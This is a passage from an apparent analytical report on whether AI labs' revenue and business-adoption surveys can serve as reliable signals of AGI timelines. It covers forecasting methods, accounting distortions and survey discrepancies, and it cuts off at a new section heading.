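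**One objection is that the argument is circular.** If a company can only earn $10 trillion by building AGI, then anyone who predicts $10 trillion in revenue has already assumed AGI. A critic compared this to concluding that a puppy must be a mutant because it has doubled in size within weeks and, on that trend, will outgrow every dog that ever lived. Someone who thinks AGI is 20 years away will expect revenue growth to slow before it reaches $10 trillion.

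One reply is that people know from other puppies that a puppy stops growing, whereas AI could in principle do everything that people do in the economy. Another is that the argument is circular only because it uses the word AGI. Without that word, the argument is that at current growth rates Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years. The critic accepted that wording.

The objection applies only to the projected part of the trend. Anthropic's revenue did grow from $9 billion to $81 billion, which should have surprised people who expected AI to remain a modest product. The growth from $81 billion to $10 trillion hasn't happened, so it isn't evidence for anything. This leaves a weaker argument, that unusually fast growth makes short timelines somewhat more likely. How much more likely depends on how strongly other views predicted a slowdown.

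**Very high revenue without AGI.** Models only a little better than today's might eventually earn $10 trillion if companies spent another decade building products around them, even if the models remained poor at skilled manual work or research. Defenders of the argument have accepted this and added a deadline. They say that if a lab earns $10 trillion by 2029, there will not have been enough time for slow adoption to explain it, so the models must be able to replace professionals in most fields. The deadline improves the argument, because revenue is much stronger evidence of capability when it has to be reached by a given date.

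**Computing power limits how fast a lab's revenue can grow.** A lab's revenue equals the amount of computing it uses to serve customers multiplied by what it earns per unit of that computing. Anthropic grew quickly in the past partly by shifting capacity towards customers, which it can't do indefinitely. If its total capacity roughly triples each year and the share serving customers stays constant, tenfold annual revenue growth requires revenue per unit to rise about 3.3-fold a year, or 11-fold over two years. Customers would have to pay far more for the same computing, which they will only do if the models become much more useful or competition weakens.

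The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which surprised even the person who had raised this objection. Its revenue per dollar of computing cost also nearly tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter. But Nolan reports that in the third quarter operating expenses rose 65 percent, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, while revenue grew only 47 percent. Anthropic blamed the resulting loss mainly on computing capacity under short-term contracts, which costs it much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. The expenses also included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. If the company was short of capacity, some of the slowdown in sales growth may reflect limited supply rather than weaker demand.

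Larsen's date for AGI also depends on his choice of company. Extrapolating the revenue of OpenAI, or of the chipmaker Nvidia, would give a different date for the same technology. On his trend, Anthropic would earn $1 trillion at the end of 2027 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, while one projection puts OpenAI at $250 billion and then $800 billion. Anyone who accepts the first premise is therefore also predicting that Anthropic will earn far more than its main rival.

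### Tying revenue to a capability score

The AI Futures Project tries to avoid a straight extrapolation over time. It relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

revenue = current revenue × 10^((future ECI − current ECI) / 15)

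One additional ECI point corresponds to about 17 percent more revenue. The project puts the ECI at 161 today and its growth at 15 points a year, so the formula reproduces Anthropic's tenfold annual revenue growth. The formula improves on Larsen's method when the ECI's growth rate changes. If companies build fewer data centers, the ECI rises more slowly and the revenue forecast is lower. If AI speeds up AI research, both rise faster.

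The forecasters then guess how much the leading company will earn when it builds the Automated Coder, and calculate when revenue will reach that level. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on the lab's profit margins and how much computing it devotes to customers, which the formula omits. The relation might not stay exponential either. To allow for this, they assume that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. If the ECI continues to gain 15 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue would then take about 18 to 21 points. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate well below fivefold between July and October, but well above sevenfold in 2026 as a whole.

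Revenue is one of the project's three ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. Another is METR's time horizon, which is the time people need for programming tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. The project had relied on this method alone, but nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about how much the growth of time horizons will accelerate, which can change the estimated date enormously.

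The remaining method extrapolates the growth of coding uplift, and the forecasters give it the most weight. The uplift that an Automated Coder would provide is easier to estimate than its revenue or time horizon, and they expect uplift to stay closer to exponential growth than time horizon. The project's full model puts the required uplift at 32x instead of Kokotajlo's 20x, but if uplift minus one doubles every five months, going from 20x to 32x takes only three and a half months. Revenue growing sixfold a year would take more than two and a half years to go from the bottom to the top of Larsen's range for revenue at AGI.

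The target for uplift is clearer than the very uncertain one for revenue, but current uplift is much harder to measure than current revenue. With a target of 20x and the same doubling time, the Automated Coder would be 44 months away at METR's lowest figure of 1.04x and 13 months away at the 4x that Anthropic's employees reported. This 31-month gap is about as large as the one that Larsen's range produces. The case for giving uplift more weight depends on how much one trusts the forecasters' estimate that it is 2x today.

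All three methods gave similar dates, which surprised the project team. Kokotajlo was struck by the result because he had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and he became slightly more confident in his forecast. The agreement shows that his beliefs about uplift, revenue and time horizon are consistent with one another. If he had expected an Automated Coder to need enormous revenue but only a small further gain in uplift, the methods would have given very different dates.

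The agreement between the three methods is weak evidence that the date is right. The same people chose the inputs for every method, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift values. The methods also differ only in how they estimate the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) that an Automated Coder would need. The same model then predicts when a lab will have that much, so a mistake about the growth of computing power would shift all three dates in the same direction.

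Two of the forecasters also adjust the model's results toward later dates. With a third team member's inputs, the model gives a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which that forecaster lowers to 60 percent because of factors the model may leave out. Lifland moves his own date later for a similar reason. An earlier version of the model predicted a comparable milestone for December 2028, while his personal estimate at the time was 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

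## How do accounting rules, price cuts and investment booms distort revenue?

All the forecasts above start from reported revenue, which accounting methods, price cuts and investors' money can distort. Some of these distortions make AI look more useful than it is and others less useful, so a planner can't correct for them with a single discount.

### Gross and net revenue

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's or Google's, which collects the payment and keeps part of it. The lab can count the full price as revenue and the platform's share as an expense (gross accounting), or count only the money it receives as revenue (net accounting). Anthropic uses the gross method, and OpenAI uses the net method for certain partner sales.

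In 2025, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar that customers spent on Anthropic's models through their platforms. The figure is a Reuters calculation, which 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relayed in Chinese. On those terms, the two methods treat a $100 sale as follows:

| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Lab's revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Expense for the platform's share | $16 | $0 |
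| Left for the lab | $84 | $84 |

The lab ends up with the same money either way, but its reported revenue is 19 percent higher under the gross method. US accounting rules allow both methods. An accounting professor quoted in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) says the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic says the whole sale belongs to it because it sets the price and provides the service. OpenAI has told investors and employees that this accounting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

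Gross accounting has a real but small effect on Anthropic's revenue. The platforms' fees came to about $351 million in 2025, or 8 percent of revenue. At the October run rate of $81 billion, the same proportion would be about $6 billion, so OpenAI's figure of "billions" is fair for 2026. Gross accounting has also made little difference to Anthropic's reported growth. Revenue grew 112-fold from 2023 to 2025, and would have grown about 105-fold under the net method if the platforms charged the same share throughout. The two figures differ because sales through Amazon and Google rose from 11 percent of revenue to 47 percent over that period.

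The choice of method matters much more for OpenAI. On 29 September 2026, Axios reported that the company's run rate was close to $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported from documents for investors that it had been close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to a timeline in 观点新媒体's *OpenAI年化收入口径分歧* (2026). Mills explained the same day that the higher figure included the partners' share of sales and came from information given to investors so they could compare OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had not lost any customers, but AI stocks still fell, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

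A 16 percent fee is too small to explain a $20 billion gap. Even if OpenAI made all its sales through partners, the partners would have to keep 29 cents of each dollar to produce a gap that large. Their share must be higher still, because many ChatGPT subscribers pay OpenAI directly. Switching methods therefore changes OpenAI's revenue by 40 percent and Anthropic's by about 8 percent, so no single conversion factor works for both.

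The $105 billion that You and Bye calculated for August adds a gross figure for Anthropic to a net one for OpenAI. Using the net method for both gives about $100 billion, and using the gross method for both gives about $121 billion, assuming that the ratio between OpenAI's two September figures also applied in August. Revenue would grow from the lower figure to the higher one in about five weeks at the growth rate of early 2026, or in less than three months at the slower rate since the summer. So the accounting method only slightly changes when revenue passes a given level.

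A change in how revenue is calculated between two readings does more harm. For example, a foundation that had agreed to act when OpenAI's run rate reached $60 billion would have acted on 29 September, then learned nine days later that the company was still $10 billion short.

### Falling prices

Revenue is price times quantity, so its growth over any period is also a product:

growth in revenue = growth in average price × growth in use

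Labs charge most business customers by the token, a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the size of the drop varied widely by task.

Falling prices can make revenue understate how far AI has spread. Suppose a law firm uses a billion tokens a month at $10 per million, for a bill of $10,000. Two years later, an equally good model costs $1 per million tokens, and the firm uses ten times as many. Its bill is still $10,000, so the lab's revenue from the firm hasn't changed.

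However, most customers don't stay at the same level of performance. Recent models earn most of Anthropic's revenue, and the best model usually costs more than an older one that matches last year's best. The equation should use the average price customers pay, which has probably fallen much less than tenfold.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. The business software site Rework reported in June, in news items listed beside its *Anthropic Filed to Go Public at $965B. The AI Vendor Calculus Changed* (2026), that token prices had fallen 67 percent that year while customers' bills rose. If that is right, customers must have more than tripled their token use, because each token cost a third as much as before. Rework also reported that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had made a 75 percent price cut permanent. Customers would have to use four times as many tokens to return DeepSeek's revenue to its level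 before the cut.

A price war could hide growing use at the most expensive labs too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. If a rival forced Anthropic to halve its prices and usage stayed the same, its revenue would halve but still exceed the cost of serving customers. Anthropic could no longer fund its research from sales, which may be why its prospectus lists price cuts as a risk. An outsider who saw only the revenue might conclude that demand for AI had collapsed.

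Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lower labs' revenue. They give customers a cheap alternative to last year's frontier models, which limits what labs can charge, and people can use them without paying any lab. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. This leaves a serious gap in revenue as a measure for safety planning, because a dangerous capability could spread widely without adding to it.

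Subscription revenue depends on the number of subscribers, not on how much they use the model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan because people used it more than expected. Revenue from such a plan understates use. It can also overstate how much subscribers value the product, since some might cancel if they had to pay the full cost. Anthropic's revenue is less exposed to these problems because business customers who pay by use supplied about 80 percent of it in the first half of 2026.

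Anthropic has also been offering lower token prices to companies that commit to minimum spending over several years. These deals reduce revenue per token now, but they could later keep revenue up after use has fallen, because customers would still owe the minimum.

### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a company that then buys the supplier's products. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's computers, the cloud company reports $8 billion in sales that its own investment funded.

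Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, rent computing power to it and resell its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports an $18 billion investment by Amazon and a commitment by Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39 percent to $46 billion in the third quarter, but, as Ehsan points out, Amazon doesn't disclose how much of it came from Anthropic. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the demand would be without the investment.

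These deals directly inflate the revenue of the cloud company, not that of the lab. A planner should therefore trust cloud revenue less than lab revenue as a sign of demand for AI. Investors' money can still raise a lab's own sales indirectly:

- A lab with plenty of capital can charge less than its costs and win customers who would not pay the full price.
- Some customers are start-ups that pay for AI out of their own investors' money. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If both depended on investors, a funding drought could remove a quarter of its sales while the models stayed the same.
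- Funding that depends on revenue gives a lab a reason to sign deals early or on generous terms. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

There is little evidence in Anthropic's accounts that it has been buying its growth with investors' money. It had raised $141 billion by the end of June (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*) and had spent only a small part of it. Mowshowitz notes that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. But these figures don't show where its customers got their money, and Anthropic has not yet been billed for most of its computing contracts.

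The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. The Bank expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion in AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and around 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers' total potential exposure is just over $4 trillion. This is the sum of their debts and commitments such as leases, guarantees and orders, not an estimate of losses.

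The Bank is concerned about financial stability and doesn't claim that AI companies' sales are fictitious. But its warning also matters for interpreting revenue figures, because sales at labs, cloud companies and chipmakers can all rise as the same money passes from one to the next, and could all fall together if lenders pulled back. When the same money drives growth in all three, that growth is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

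### One month multiplied by twelve

Willison gives an extreme example of how one unusual month can distort a run rate. In May, an AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had not limited its employees' use. Multiplied by 12, that spending would add $6 billion to a run rate, so it could have accounted for 13 percent of Anthropic's $47 billion run rate at the time. The story is anonymous and may be exaggerated, but smaller accidents of the same kind must be common. Ehsan adds that the run rate can include sales to customers who later turn out to have broken Anthropic's rules.

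People also mistake run rates for annual revenue. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion. Fast growth explains the gap, since the run rate started the year at $1 billion. If it had risen by the same percentage every month, revenue for the year would have been (9 − 1) / ln 9, or $3.6 billion. If it had risen by the same number of dollars every month, revenue would have been $5 billion. The actual figure lies between the two, which supports the run rate that Anthropic announced.

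That run rate was too low as a forecast, since Anthropic earned far more than $9 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. If sales had stopped growing in January, $9 billion would have been about right, and if they had started to fall, it would have been too high. A run rate is best read as an estimate of current sales, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

### Checks on revenue

An audit can establish that sales took place and that the company followed the accounting rules, so it would expose invented revenue. But both the gross and the net method follow the rules, so an audit would not have prevented the confusion over OpenAI. Audits also take time. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the third-quarter results that revealed Anthropic's slowdown are unaudited. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus also carries the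 standard notice that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy. Profit is a worse signal than revenue in these accounts. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion arose because investors thought better of the company, which raised the value of the notes and other financial instruments it had issued to them.

Cash flow is harder to inflate than revenue. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using up $2 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. So customers are paying their bills. But cash flow doesn't show whether they are paying from profits or from their own investors' money, and supplier credit can inflate it. For instance, the chip company Broadcom is financing Anthropic's chip rent with up to $42 billion in notes, whose interest accumulates instead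 of being due in cash.

Counting the tokens a lab serves would solve the problem of falling prices, since it measures use directly. But tokens differ in value. A small model may use as many tokens for small talk as a large one needs to find a flaw in a bank's software. An agent that keeps rereading the same files uses more tokens without doing more work. Labs would also have to publish their counts in a consistent way.

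When token counts aren't available, the cost of serving customers is a rough substitute. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while its cost of serving customers was only 2.35 times as high. Revenue per dollar of serving cost rose about sixfold, from $1.14 to $6.80. One explanation is that better chips and software let Anthropic produce far more tokens per dollar, in which case use grew much faster than costs. The other is that customers paid more for the same amount of computing because they found the models more valuable. Both explanations involve real progress, but they imply very different growth in use, and the accounts don't show how much each contributed.

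The same figures can be used to check margins. A lab that earns $6.80 for each dollar it spends on serving customers is not, on average, selling below cost. But this check depends on the lab's own decision about which computing counts as serving customers and which as research. Sacra's ratio includes both, so it doesn't depend on that decision. By that measure, Anthropic earned $1.72 per dollar of computing in the third quarter, down from $2.08 in the second. The decline came mainly from $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, so it reflects how Anthropic bought capacity more than it reflects customer demand.

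Customer retention is the best, though imperfect, way to tell lasting demand from a fad. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent at the end of September. On the usual definition, this means that customers who were already buying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Total quarterly revenue grew about 12-fold over the same year, so roughly three-quarters of the latest revenue came from those customers. Such a large increase among people who had already used the product for a year is hard to explain by accounting or novelty.

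Retention measures past spending, however, and most of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, less than its second-quarter revenue. The client that overspent by accident would also have raised the retention figure. Anthropic disclosed its retention because it was selling shares to the public, whereas much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's revenue comes from press reports about documents meant for investors.

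## Why do surveys disagree about how many businesses use AI?

Statistical offices, payment companies and consultancies count, without relying on the labs, how many businesses use AI, so people who distrust the labs' revenue figures can use these counts instead. The latest results range from 20 percent to almost 90 percent of businesses. They can all be correct, because these organisations ask different people different questions.

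### The newest figures

The US Census Bureau runs its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks, asking whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 of 1.2 million businesses, and a given business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share answering yes rose from 17.3 percent in the first half of November 2025 to 25.0 percent in the second half of October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

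Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys businesses once a year and leaves out those with fewer than ten employees. It found that 19.95 percent of the businesses it covers used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports national figures from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark. For the UK, the Office for National Statistics' *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) reports that 25 percent of businesses used AI in late December 2025.

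Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, uses payment records instead of a survey, checking whether each customer paid for an AI product during the month. Its economist Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8 percent did in October. The highest figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey. Benaich (2026) reports in *AI adoption in 2026* that nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function.

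*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), covers two more US surveys, one of workers about their own AI use and one of senior business leaders about their firms' use.

| Source | Who supplies the data | What counts as use | What the percentage is a share of | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Firms | 19 October to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
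| Eurostat | EU firms with at least 10 employees | Any of several listed AI technologies | Firms | 2025 | 20.0% |
| ONS | UK businesses | Current use of some form of AI | Firms | Late December 2025 | 25% |
| Ramp | More than 85,000 US customers | A payment for an AI product that month | Ramp's customers | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Respondents, weighted by their country's share of world GDP | May to June 2026 | Almost 90% |
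| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior leaders of US firms | The firm has adopted AI | Workers, counted through their employers | November 2025 | 78% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers | Own use of generative AI for work | Workers | November 2025 | 41% |

### Counting firms or counting workers

Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms. One hundred of them have 45 employees each and use AI, and the other 900 have five employees each and don't. Someone who counts firms finds that 10 percent use AI. Someone who counts workers finds that 50 percent work at a firm that uses AI, because each group of firms employs 4,500 people. If 40 percent of the staff at the larger firms use AI themselves, a survey that asks workers about their own use gives a third correct answer, 20 percent.

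The three figures also change for different reasons. If 90 of the small firms adopt AI, the share of firms that use AI almost doubles, from 10 to 19 percent, while the share of workers employed at those firms rises only from 50 to 55 percent. If the larger firms instead get 80 percent of their staff to use AI, the share of workers who use it doubles to 40 percent and the other two figures don't change.

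The same effect appears in real data, though it is smaller. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. Firms that used AI therefore had about twice as many employees on average as those that didn't.

Weighting firms by employment raises the Census Bureau's figure from 18 to 32 percent. The 78 percent from business leaders also measures the share of workers whose employers use AI, so the remaining gap of 46 percentage points must have other causes. According to the news site TechInformed, the causes the Federal Reserve suggests include how the question is framed, how substantial the use has to be, what the respondent knows about the firm, and a wish to look modern. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) notes that Allen cites a review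 of 16 surveys in which adoption at work ranged from about 5 to 40 percent.

### What counts as using AI

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), that wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. A building firm that used ChatGPT only to write quotes and letters could correctly answer no.

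The Bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions" on 17 November. The share of firms answering yes had grown from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, and it jumped to about 18 percent under the new wording (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Some of the jump may be real growth, because a government shutdown interrupted the survey that autumn. But the old figure had been rising by only about four points a year, so two missing months would account for less than one point.

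The new wording raised the figure much more for large firms. Willison finds that the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent by February 2026. This may be because large firms have more departments that don't make anything themselves, such as legal and human resources.

The old question also gave a misleading picture of AI use at large firms. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Bureau's data in which use by these firms had fallen from around 14 percent to 12 percent over the summer. Many readers could have concluded that adoption had peaked. Under the broader question, use by firms of that size has risen steadily since, to 40.7 percent in October 2026.

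### Use that firms don't report

Employers don't know about all of their workers' AI use. At the end of 2025, 41 percent of US workers said they used generative AI for work, but only 32 percent worked at firms that reported any use. Even if everyone at those firms used it, 9 percent of all workers would have been using it at firms that reported none. If only half of the employees at those firms used it, which is more realistic, the figure would be 25 percent of all workers, or more than a third of the staff at firms that reported none.

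This calculation assumes that the two surveys cover the same workers and the same period of use, but the Census Bureau asks only about the last two weeks and doesn't survey government departments or self-employed people without employees. Still, a gap this large suggests that many people use AI at work without their managers counting it as use by the business.

The ONS finds that large firms are much more likely than small ones to say they don't know how many of their staff use AI. The person who fills in the form for a company with 10,000 employees may have no way to find out.

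Payment records avoid this problem but miss some AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's payment data leave out free tools and AI features built into other software. The data also don't distinguish a business that depends on AI from one with a single forgotten subscription.

### Who is in the sample

Ramp has long argued that the official count is too low. In Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Kharazian calls the old Census estimates of 3 to 9 percent implausible, compares them with Ramp's own 46.6 percent, and blames the survey question's phrase about goods and services. The Census estimate jumped after the bureau reworded the question, which supports his explanation, but the gap didn't close. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) put adoption in March at 50.4 percent by Ramp's measure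 and 18.9 percent by the Census Bureau's.

Ramp's customer base probably explains much of the remaining gap, since a business that chooses a modern payments platform is likely to be quick to try other software too. Neither industry nor size alone explains the gap. In the Census Bureau's data for early May, 39.7 percent of firms in the information sector and 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. Even if all of Ramp's customers belonged to one of these groups, the Bureau's method would have given a figure below 50 percent. So either Ramp's customers are unusual in other ways, or the Bureau is still missing some AI use.

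McKinsey's sample is further from the average business. About 36 percent of its respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, which very few businesses have. A respondent at such a company can truthfully say it uses AI even if only one department in twenty does.

Three British surveys show how much results depend on who responds. The ONS found that 25 percent of businesses use AI. The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) found 41 percent, but only among the 86 percent of businesses that handle digitised data. If the others use no AI, that is 35 percent of all businesses. The British Chambers of Commerce found 54 percent in March 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). Large companies don't explain the higher figure, because about 94 percent of the respondents came from small and medium-sized firms.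 Businesses that use AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

### Whether a firm uses AI and how much

All the business surveys above measure breadth, meaning how many firms use AI at all. Intensity, or how much they use it, can be very different. The two are connected as follows:

average use per worker = share of workers at firms with AI × share of those workers who use it × use per user

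In the imaginary economy above, the first two terms are 50 and 40 percent. If each user spends 1.5 hours a week with AI, the average over all workers is 0.3 hours. Because neither percentage can exceed 100, the first term can at most double and the second can grow by at most a factor of 2.5. The third term, hours per user, has no such ceiling, especially if one person can run many AI agents at once.

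McKinsey's figure for AI use has little room left to rise. Its *AI at work but not at scale* reported that 88 percent of respondents' organisations used AI in 2025, ten percentage points more than a year earlier, though only 7 percent had fully scaled it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found about the same level of use, but also found that the share of large organisations scaling up AI agents in at least one function rose from 27 to 40 percent over the year. A planner who watched only the overall figure would miss that growth and think that adoption had stopped.

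Ramp's data show the same contrast within a few months. In July, 56 percent of its customers paid for AI. Median spending was $12 per employee per month, compared with $7,401 among the top 1 percent of spenders, TechInformed reported. By October, the share of customers paying for AI had risen by less than a percentage point, but median spending had risen by more than a third, to $16.32, and spending among the top 1 percent had grown by a similar proportion, to about $10,200.

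As with the labs' revenue, growth in spending understates growth in use when prices fall. Kharazian reports that spending rose 1.65 percent in October, while the average price per token fell 21 percent in a month, so customers must have used around 28 percent more tokens (1.0165 / 0.79 ≈ 1.29, or slightly less using token spending alone). In the same month, the share of firms paying for AI rose by one percentage point. Some of the price drop may reflect a shift to cheaper kinds of use, so useful work probably grew by less than token use.

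Kharazian also gives a reason to doubt that intensity is rising everywhere. In Ramp's data, 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, and most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Elsewhere, use is shallow:

- TechRadar's *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI* reports ONS figures showing that British firms with AI used an average of 1.6 kinds of it in 2026, compared with 1.4 three years earlier.
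- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.
- McKinsey found no growth in the use of agents among smaller organisations, where it stayed at 22 percent.

Spending by the top 1 percent of firms therefore indicates how much AI is worth to the businesses best placed to use it, while spending by the median firm indicates how far AI has spread into ordinary work. Spending by the top firms should also respond sooner to a better model. Neither measure shows which decisions people have handed over to AI or whether AI has raised output.

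### Which series could serve as a trigger

No adoption series is at once frequent, constant in its definition and hard for interested parties to influence.

The Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and publishes the results quickly. It released the figures for the two weeks to 4 October on 22 October. But individual rounds are noisy. The share of firms using AI was 18.9 percent in late January 2026, 17.5 percent two weeks later and 18.9 percent again in early March. A trigger set at 18.5 percent would have fired, reversed and fired again within six weeks. Averaging six rounds removes most of this noise and includes every group of businesses in the rotation once, but it adds about five weeks of delay.

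The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. TechInformed describes a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared these expectations with later results. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025 just over 20 percent expected to use AI, and just over 21 percent did. In the spring of 2026 no more than 23 percent expected to be using AI within six months, but 25 percent were using it by the end of October. Expectations are accurate enough to give early notice that adoption will reach a threshold, although they would probably miss a sudden acceleration.

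The Bureau's weakness is that it changes its question. On 19 October 2026, less than a year after the first change, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order from President Trump. The last result under the old wording was 24.6 percent, and the first two under the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent. If the trend since July had continued, those two would have been about 25.1 and 25.6 percent, but the shortfall is within the survey's usual noise. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" has risen to 13.9 percent, though nobody has established that the new name is the cause. If all of those firms used AI, the true share would be close to 39 percent. The change also shows that a government can alter an official series for reasons unrelated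 to measurement.

Ramp publishes its index monthly, within about two weeks, and a business can't exaggerate its AI use without paying for it. But Ramp controls the method and has changed it more than once. In 2025 it reported a fall in adoption, then a month later updated its model to capture AI spending it had been missing, as *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* explains. Its sample has also grown from over 30,000 businesses to more than 85,000, so a change in the index can reflect new customers rather than a change in how businesses behave. Ramp could solve this by also publishing results for a fixed group of customers.

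The other series are less suitable. Eurostat's comes out once a year, and McKinsey's is also yearly and has little room left to rise. The ONS survey is more frequent, but *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) warns that the ONS often adds, removes or amends questions. Surveys of workers capture use that managers miss, but some are published late. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) describes a Census Bureau household survey from June 2025 whose results came out in April 2026.

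The Census Bureau's figure, averaged over six rounds and preferably weighted by employment, is the best choice for a trigger based on how widely AI has spread. AI spending per employee at a fixed group of Ramp's customers would be better for a trigger based on how heavily businesses rely on AI. A planner could require both to pass a threshold, since a change in the wording of the Census Bureau's survey wouldn't affect Ramp's records.

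A change in a survey's wording can set off a trigger on its own, as can confusion like that over OpenAI's run rate. Suppose that in September 2025 a foundation had agreed to act once 15 percent of US firms used AI. The Bureau's figure was then about 10 percent and had grown by 68 percent in a year, according to Allen. At that rate, it would have reached 15 percent around the middle of 2026. But the first result under the new question was 17.3 percent, so the foundation would have acted about half a year early because the wording had changed.

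The foundation could have tried to convert its threshold. The overall figure rose about 1.7-fold at the break, so 15 percent under the old question corresponds to roughly 26 percent under the new one. But a foundation watching large firms would have needed to multiply by 2.5, and nobody could have known either multiplier in advance. It is safer to write the exact question into the trigger and suspend the trigger if the question changes. The Bureau could make a conversion reliable by asking a random half of its sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few rounds.

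## Why is AI slow to appear in productivity and GDP figures?

The simplest reason AI is hard to find in productivity and GDP figures is that most firms with AI still use it only lightly. Economists also think that firms have to do a lot of unrecorded work before they benefit from a new technology, and that the national accounts miss some of what AI companies produce. Weak productivity growth may therefore mean that AI is doing little, but that reading would mislead a planner if AI is doing a lot that nobody counts.

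### Computers and electric motors

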